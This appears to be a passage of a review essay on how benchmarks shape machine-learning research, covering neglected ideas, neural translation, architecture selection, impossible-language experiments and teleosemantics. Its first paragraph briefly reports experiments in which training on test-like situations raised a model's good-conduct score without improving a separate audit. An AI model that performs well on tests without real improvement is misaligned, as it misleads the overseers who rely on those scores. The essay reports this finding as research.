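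Lotfi and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because developers now want models that are safe and interpretable as well as capable. People can usually agree on whether a photograph contains a bird, but they disagree about what an aligned model would do, so a benchmark may favor whichever definition someone wrote down first. In the Anthropic experiments on good conduct, training on test-like situations improved the test score but not the results of the separate audit. The researchers discovered this by running a second evaluation, which is a reason to use more kinds of test rather than to rely on tests less.

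The historical examples are weak evidence because they include only ideas that survived. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that didn't, and compare their position to the case for protecting species before anyone knows which will prove essential. That is a reasonable argument for variety, but it gives no estimate of how much the field is losing.

A field can also neglect a good idea without benchmarks. Neural networks suffered one of their worst setbacks after 1969, when a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks could not solve certain problems. According to Koch and Peterson, the AI community at the time ran on reputation and publicity, and had no shared tests on which a neglected method could have outperformed its rivals.

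### Neural translation as a test of the argument

Lotfi and colleagues give machine translation as their most detailed example of an established approach holding back a new one. Statistical systems, which choose translations based on how often words and phrases appear in translated texts, dominated the field for decades. Researchers had tried neural networks by 1997, but neural systems began to outperform statistical ones only around 2014. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the tests, tools and accumulated engineering all suited statistical systems, so a neural system had to be competitive almost at the first attempt. They accept that benchmarks did not prevent the switch to neural systems and eventually confirmed it.

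Showing that the tests delayed neural translation would require evidence that it could have worked well earlier. Limited computing power is an obvious alternative explanation. According to Koch and Peterson, researchers first showed in 2007 that graphics processors could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. If hardware was the main obstacle, reliance on benchmarks can account for at most about seven of the seventeen years. Before 2007, a low score was probably an accurate sign that neural systems translated badly. Lotfi and colleagues give no scores for the two approaches over time and no cases of funders or reviewers turning neural projects down, so we can't tell from their example whether benchmarks delayed neural translation or it was not yet practical.

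The neural systems' eventual win is better evidence for shared tests than against them. They won on benchmarks that supporters of the statistical approach had long accepted, so the result was hard to dismiss. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson describes something similar in image recognition. Deep learning carried a stigma there, and it took striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark that everyone understood, to start changing minds. Counting the 1987 speech contest, shared tests helped overturn the prevailing opinion in three fields.

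### Fast progress towards goals that have a slope

Donoho makes the strongest case for the system. He attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to three practices that matured together: researchers share data, share code that others can rerun, and compete on tasks with a public score. With all three, a researcher can repeat a rival's experiment within minutes of hearing about it and start changing it. If any one is missing, progress slows. The Netflix Prize, for example, offered a common dataset and a score, but teams generally didn't share their code, so others couldn't build on it.

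Most of Donoho's evidence is also historical, and some of it supports Lotfi and colleagues' argument. He points out that other methods could have matched AlexNet's winning score in the 2012 ImageNet contest. He suggests that if somebody had entered one of them, it might have attracted the investment that went to deep learning. He means that the practices matter more than which method won. But it also follows that a decade of research may have depended on who entered the contest that year.

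Protein-structure prediction is a second such case. Its contest began in 1994 and, by Donoho's account, followed all three practices. Sharing and competition improved the existing methods gradually for many years, but the largest gain came suddenly and required ideas from another field, machine learning.

Today's leading laboratories mostly keep only the third practice. They publish scores but not training text or code, much as the Netflix teams did. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, notes that even when a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can learn only a limited amount about it without knowing what text it was trained on. Competition between such companies still determines which designs receive investment, but without much of the sharing that Donoho credits for the speed of progress. Open projects such as Olmo share more.

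Recht's reply to Donoho, which Lotfi and colleagues quote, compares machine learning to a vast parallel search that fixates on goals where hill climbing works and ignores the rest. Hill climbing means keeping any change that raises the score. It requires a test that gives a slightly better method a slightly better score, so it fails when every method scores zero or when nobody has written a test. Even so, in 2025 Recht called open data, rerunnable code and competitive testing powerful tools for reducing uncertainty.

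Developers can sometimes find a way to measure gradual progress where they had none, as they do for hard mathematics problems by using bits per byte or hints. But these methods need a known correct answer, so they don't help with goals such as interpretability, where researchers still disagree about what would count as success.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

In one of the few measurements of how ideas fare under this system, Koch and Peterson estimated how often AI researchers published on different machine-learning methods between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning jumped in 2013, while work on the other methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field fell sharply. But researchers did not abandon them, and an idea can find a later use as long as somebody is still working on it. Lotfi and colleagues also cite an analysis of 110,000 AI papers that found the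 variety of topics had stopped growing. Neither measurement separates the effect of benchmarks from that of company money, the price of computing or the success of deep learning, and Lotfi and colleagues say that benchmarks are not the only cause.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences rank papers in several ways, such as by novelty and by benchmark results, and accept the best from each ranking. Conferences could also draw lots among papers of nearly equal merit, and funders could support unproven work for a limited time. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can tell in advance which neglected ideas deserve support. They report no trial of parallel rankings, but one would be simple to run. A conference could record which ranking it used to accept each paper and check some years later how many other researchers had used the work.

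Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that machine-learning conferences should have a track for refutations and critiques. Such a track could remove false claims of improvement from the record, including some baselines that new ideas should never have had to beat. It would not help an idea whose early scores really are low. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular new questions, published margins of error and rules for retiring a benchmark. Those changes would make it easier to tell which leading model is better, but researchers would still be competing for the same kind of score.

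Publishing learning curves, as early machine-learning papers often did, might do more for unproven methods. A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Koch and Peterson report that tables of top scores have largely replaced these curves. A learning curve can show that a method learns quickly from little data long before the method wins at full scale, so reviewers don't have to guess how useful it might be in ten years. BabyLM's limit on training words has a similar effect.

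All of these proposals except the one for funding target published research, but companies spend most of the money. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A conference can publish a promising design that scores badly, but only a few companies can afford to test whether it works in a very large model.

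## What benchmark success shows about how a model learned

Years of competition on language tests have left researchers with designs that are unusually good at language. Chemla and Nefdt think this weakens the popular argument that a language model's success is evidence that a child could learn language without inborn help. If researchers have already selected models for their skill with language, the models' success is less informative about children.

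### The dispute over innate grammar

Noam Chomsky and many other linguists hold that the speech children hear is too limited and imperfect to explain the grammar they end up knowing. *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) gives a Dutch example. Dutch speakers often shorten "dat is goed" ("that is good") to "das goed", but they never shorten "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is") to "ik weet wat das". No parent teaches this difference, yet children get it right. Chomsky's explanation is Universal Grammar, an inborn endowment that limits which grammars a child will consider. Opponents think general learning abilities are enough.

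Language models seemed to settle the debate for some opponents of innate grammar, such as the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi. A model starts with random weights and no rules of grammar, and after training on text it writes fluent English. Defenders of innate grammar reply that children learn very differently. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that infants can build syntactic structures even without relevant examples in what they hear, and models need far more text than any child encounters. Chemla and Nefdt object instead that the model may not have started as a blank slate.

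### Selection before training

Their argument has four steps:

1. Training fits a model's weights to text. Researchers usually compare this to a child acquiring a language.
2. Researchers also choose the model's design. Over many generations of models they have kept the designs that did well, much as natural selection shapes a species.
3. No learner is equally good at everything. A design that survived this selection probably has biases that suit language, meaning that it learns the patterns of language more readily than other patterns.
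4. A trained model's success therefore depends on the biases of its design as well as on the text.

If this is right, the success of language models doesn't show that a learner without such biases could acquire language from text. Suppose a breeder breeds only from the best herding dogs for fifty generations. If the next puppy learns to herd sheep in a week, that isn't evidence that a wolf could. The argument doesn't support Universal Grammar either. Chemla and Nefdt think a model's failures are as hard to interpret as its successes, since a model may have different biases from a child's.

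Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also conclude that language models leave the dispute open, but they compare training itself to evolution. In their account, a trained model may have evolved something like the knowledge of language that people are born with. The comparison has two weaknesses. Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss, a difference that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls crucial. A trained model has also learned thousands of English words, which no newborn has. Chemla and Nefdt avoid the second problem by comparing only the choice of a model's design to evolution.

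One proposal is to test learners that nobody selected for language. If such a learner acquired grammar from text, selection for language could not explain its success, and the result would be strong evidence that language needs no specially selected biases. A failure would be much weaker evidence that it does, because most untuned designs do badly at most tasks. Suitable learners are also hard to find. Convolutional networks, for example, became successful in image recognition, but each of their units takes input from a small neighbourhood, which is also useful for language.

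### Which scores chose the transformer

Chemla and Nefdt don't trace which scores led researchers to adopt the transformer, but its known history mostly supports their argument. Its inventors introduced it in 2017 with results on translation and on dividing English sentences into phrases. BERT, the model that made GLUE popular, is also a transformer. The selection is even more direct in the BabyLM contest, where later winners built on designs that had scored well on minimal pairs.

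But researchers also dropped the designs that were closest to linguistic theory. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes networks that process a sentence along its grammatical tree. These networks needed somewhat less text but still far more than a child, and the field moved on to flexible designs that assume little about language. Selecting designs by score evidently did not favour those that resembled a built-in grammar.

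According to Futrell and Mahowald, transformers have soft biases, meaning that they can represent a huge range of patterns but learn some much more easily than others. They more easily learn patterns with information locality, where words that predict each other tend to be close together, as "brown" and "box" are in "big brown box". They have more trouble learning rules whose result flips with any small change to the input, such as a rule that a word is correct only if it contains an odd number of some sound. A transformer can represent such a rule, but gradient descent rarely finds it, because almost any change to the weights would break it. Such rules are also rare in human languages.

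Futrell and Mahowald trace the first bias to the task of predicting the next token and the second to the way training moves through the possible weights. Neither explanation involves benchmarks, so selection on benchmark scores may not be the main source of these biases. Chemla and Nefdt are probably still right that transformers have biases that suit language, but the comparison with natural selection looks weaker.

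Using tests written after a design was settled answers only part of the objection. BLiMP appeared two years after the transformer, so nobody can have chosen the transformer for its score on BLiMP's particular sentences. But the design may still suit language in general, which is what Chemla and Nefdt have in mind. Similarly, children learn words coined after humans evolved, and Chomsky would not count that as evidence against an inborn grammar.

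Transformers also work well on images and proteins, so their biases can't be useful only for language. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics, Futrell and Mahowald call them domain-general learners for this reason, and see no conflict between being domain-general and having biases that suit language. For example, nearby words help predict each other, as do nearby parts of an image, so a preference for local patterns would help with both. Researchers also adapted transformers to each new field and selected them on its benchmarks, so success there is not a clean test of the original design. The evidence from other fields suggests that the biases language requires are broad, but it doesn't show that language requires none.

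### How many bits a choice can carry

The two-bit limit on what a choice among four models can convey about a benchmark has a general form. For a choice among k designs,

information from the benchmark ≤ log₂ k bits

Choosing among the 25 corpora in DataDecide provides at most 4.6 bits of information. If a field made 1,000 such choices, each among ten designs, the total would be at most about 3,300 bits, enough to store roughly 400 letters of plain text. A full reference grammar of English has more than a thousand pages, so choosing designs by their scores in this way could not have built anything that detailed into an architecture.

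The limit applies only to the information that scores contribute. Researchers can build as much knowledge of language as they like into the designs they propose. A few bits can also settle something important. For example, the choice between having a network read sentences from left to right or in both directions is worth at most one bit, but it affects what the network learns from every sentence.

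Selecting individual documents can convey far more. Keeping one page in ten involves up to 0.47 bits per page:

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

For a billion pages, that comes to 470 million bits. But the selection can't convey more about a benchmark than the benchmark contains. BETR used about 14,000 practice questions. If each question contains 500 bits, which is a guess, the limit would be 7 million bits, still about 2,000 times the total for the 1,000 design choices.

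This information goes into the training text, not the architecture. The equivalent for a child would be someone choosing what the child hears in order to raise the child's exam results. Even a little chosen text can matter. The GPT-2 model, for example, improved on one construction after about 30 sentences were added. A model's success after training on selected text is therefore weak evidence about what a child could learn from ordinary speech.

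### Languages that no one speaks

Chomsky and two co-authors claimed in 2023 that language models learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as languages that are possible for them. If so, the models would lack the biases that make people learn one kind and not the other. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They created each language by applying a rule to every sentence of the BabyLM text, then trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on it.

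Some rules shuffled or reversed the tokens, and others moved a marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural. In the control language, the marker came right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". In one impossible version, it came four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". People are not thought to learn grammar rules that rely on counting words.

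Kallini and colleagues compared the models by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The control languages had the lowest perplexity throughout training, but the differences were large only for some of the shuffles. The differences were small for the marker rules, so the researchers also measured how well each model predicted the marker itself. The control model did this best. They also examined the models' internals and found that all three tracked agreement in the same way, though the control model learned to do so earlier. They suggest that GPT-2 learns real English more easily because of its bias towards information locality.

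The random shuffle is poor evidence of any bias, because it is harder for every possible learner. Ten different tokens can appear in 3.6 million orders, so shuffling them at random can add as much as 22 bits that no learner could predict, or 2.2 bits per token. The fixed rules are a fairer test, because a learner that knew the rule could undo it and give each changed sentence the same probability as the original.

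Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, also object to the fixed shuffle because it reorders sentences of each length differently, so a model has to learn many arbitrary languages at once. They point out that GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages, including partly reversed English, almost as easily as English. They conclude that language models lack the human biases that let children learn quickly.

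Futrell and Mahowald, co-authors of the Kallini study, reply that all the impossible versions were harder to learn than English, and that a model can be informative without failing on every impossible language. They also question whether people would fail to learn such languages. In a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

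Newer experiments have given less clear results. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared nine languages with versions altered in six ways. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but fully reversing each sentence made only two harder. The reported computing time implies one training run per dataset, and Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their training settings could have affected the results. *Anything Goes?* (2025), another study of several languages, found some human-like preferences but no clear line between all real languages and all impossible ones.

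Reversed text gives especially inconsistent results. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 reached a final loss of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version. Reversal leaves the distances between words unchanged, so a bias towards locality can't easily explain such a large gap. The experiment had only one run per language.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether size matters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each impossible language than on its control.

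| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Every second token moved to the end | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Reversed from a random point | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

The larger models show smaller gaps, except on the random shuffle, and Jia and colleagues conclude that scale lets models master impossible languages. That conclusion fits Chomsky's claim better than the GPT-2 results do. But the larger models had already trained on huge amounts of ordinary text, and the researchers only fine-tuned them on the changed sentences. A model that knows English may only need to learn how to unscramble it, which is easier than learning the scrambled language from scratch.

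The choice of measure also exaggerates how much the gaps shrink. The larger models have much lower losses on everything, including normal English. The fixed shuffle raises the loss above that on normal English by 15% for GPT-2, 21% for Llama and 17% for Qwen. By this relative measure, only the verb marker rule became clearly easier for the largest model.

GPT-2's preference for English in the Kallini study fits Chemla and Nefdt's argument, since researchers had selected its architecture on natural languages. Ziv and colleagues, with Chemla as a co-author, found that GPT-2 learned reversed Italian as easily as Italian, which fits less well with the idea that selection gave transformers biases suited to language. This is possibly because benchmark scores rise when a model learns real languages but don't fall when it also learns impossible ones. A bias that helps with both would then survive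 selection as well as a more human-like bias would.

Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose to search for architectures that better separate possible languages from impossible ones, for example by limiting a model's memory for distant words. They would test each new design on both kinds of language and use the results to improve the next one. This would turn impossible languages into a development benchmark. If the search succeeded, the final model's preference for possible languages would not be evidence that such a preference arises without selection. The search could still show which changes to a network are enough to produce that preference.

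Tim Hunter argues that the original study did not compare impossible languages with languages whose rules depend on phrases. A rule that places a marker right after the verb, for instance, doesn't require a model to recognise phrases. Hunter designed new language pairs that would bring the test closer to what linguists disagree about.

### Whether selection can give a model's states a meaning

Some philosophers also use selection to explain how a state inside a brain or a machine can be about something. On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function, which depends on what selection or learning favoured it for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons that respond to edges in a visual scene. Natural selection favoured these neurons because their activity carried information about edges. Detecting edges is therefore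 their function, and firing when no edge is present is an error. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not an error, because indicating fire is not a function of smoke.

A language model trained on text has no direct contact with most of what the text describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this rules out meaning. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, but they can still think about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that developers' many design choices may count as a history of selection, at least as much as they do for other artefacts. They add that on some theories learning alone is enough.

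Choosing designs by benchmark seems a poor way to give particular states a function. A benchmark compares whole models, and a choice among 25 of them can't single out the state that carries information about Paris. Natural selection also acts on whole organisms, but over many generations it can separate the effect of one inherited trait from the effects of others. When developers train each new model from scratch, it inherits the design but not the weights. Selection could then more easily give a function to part of the design, such as a layer that uses distant words, than to a state that forms during training. The case for states having functions is stronger when developers choose a checkpoint and continue training it, because the next model inherits the checkpoint's weights.

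*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that comes into existence by chance and so has no evolutionary history. The thought experiment raises another difficulty for the idea that benchmark comparisons give a model's states their meaning. Suppose two laboratories arrive at identical weights by the same training, one after comparing hundreds of designs on benchmarks and the other at its first attempt. If meaning came from the benchmark comparisons, only the first model's states would mean anything, although both models would work in exactly the same way. It seems more plausible that the states get their function, and so their meaning, from the training the two models share.

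*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* takes this approach and says that the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing the training loss. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) doubts that pretraining alone can supply a function that involves the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the internal states of a pretrained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards the human beliefs expressed in text and ratings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects to Coelho Mollo and Millière on similar grounds. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that natural selection shaped for tasks like feeding and fleeing, whereas people select language models for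 producing suitable language. In Cojocariu's view, the models' connection to the world is only derived from that of the raters.

These objections are strongest when people decide which answers count as correct. If most annotators share a misconception, a model that repeats it will score higher than one that is right. The objections are weaker when a program checks the result, because whether code passes its tests does not depend on what anyone believes about it. People still write the tests, but the selection depends partly on what the code does. On a teleosemantic view, states that help a model predict the behaviour of code would therefore more plausibly be about something outside the text than states that help it answer trivia questions.

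*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a model can deal competently with the world without having states directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned. If so, a high score doesn't show whether the model's states represent the world or human beliefs about it. A model that tracked human beliefs would give the same answers as one that tracked the facts on every question where those beliefs are true, and benchmark writers try to include only questions of that kind.
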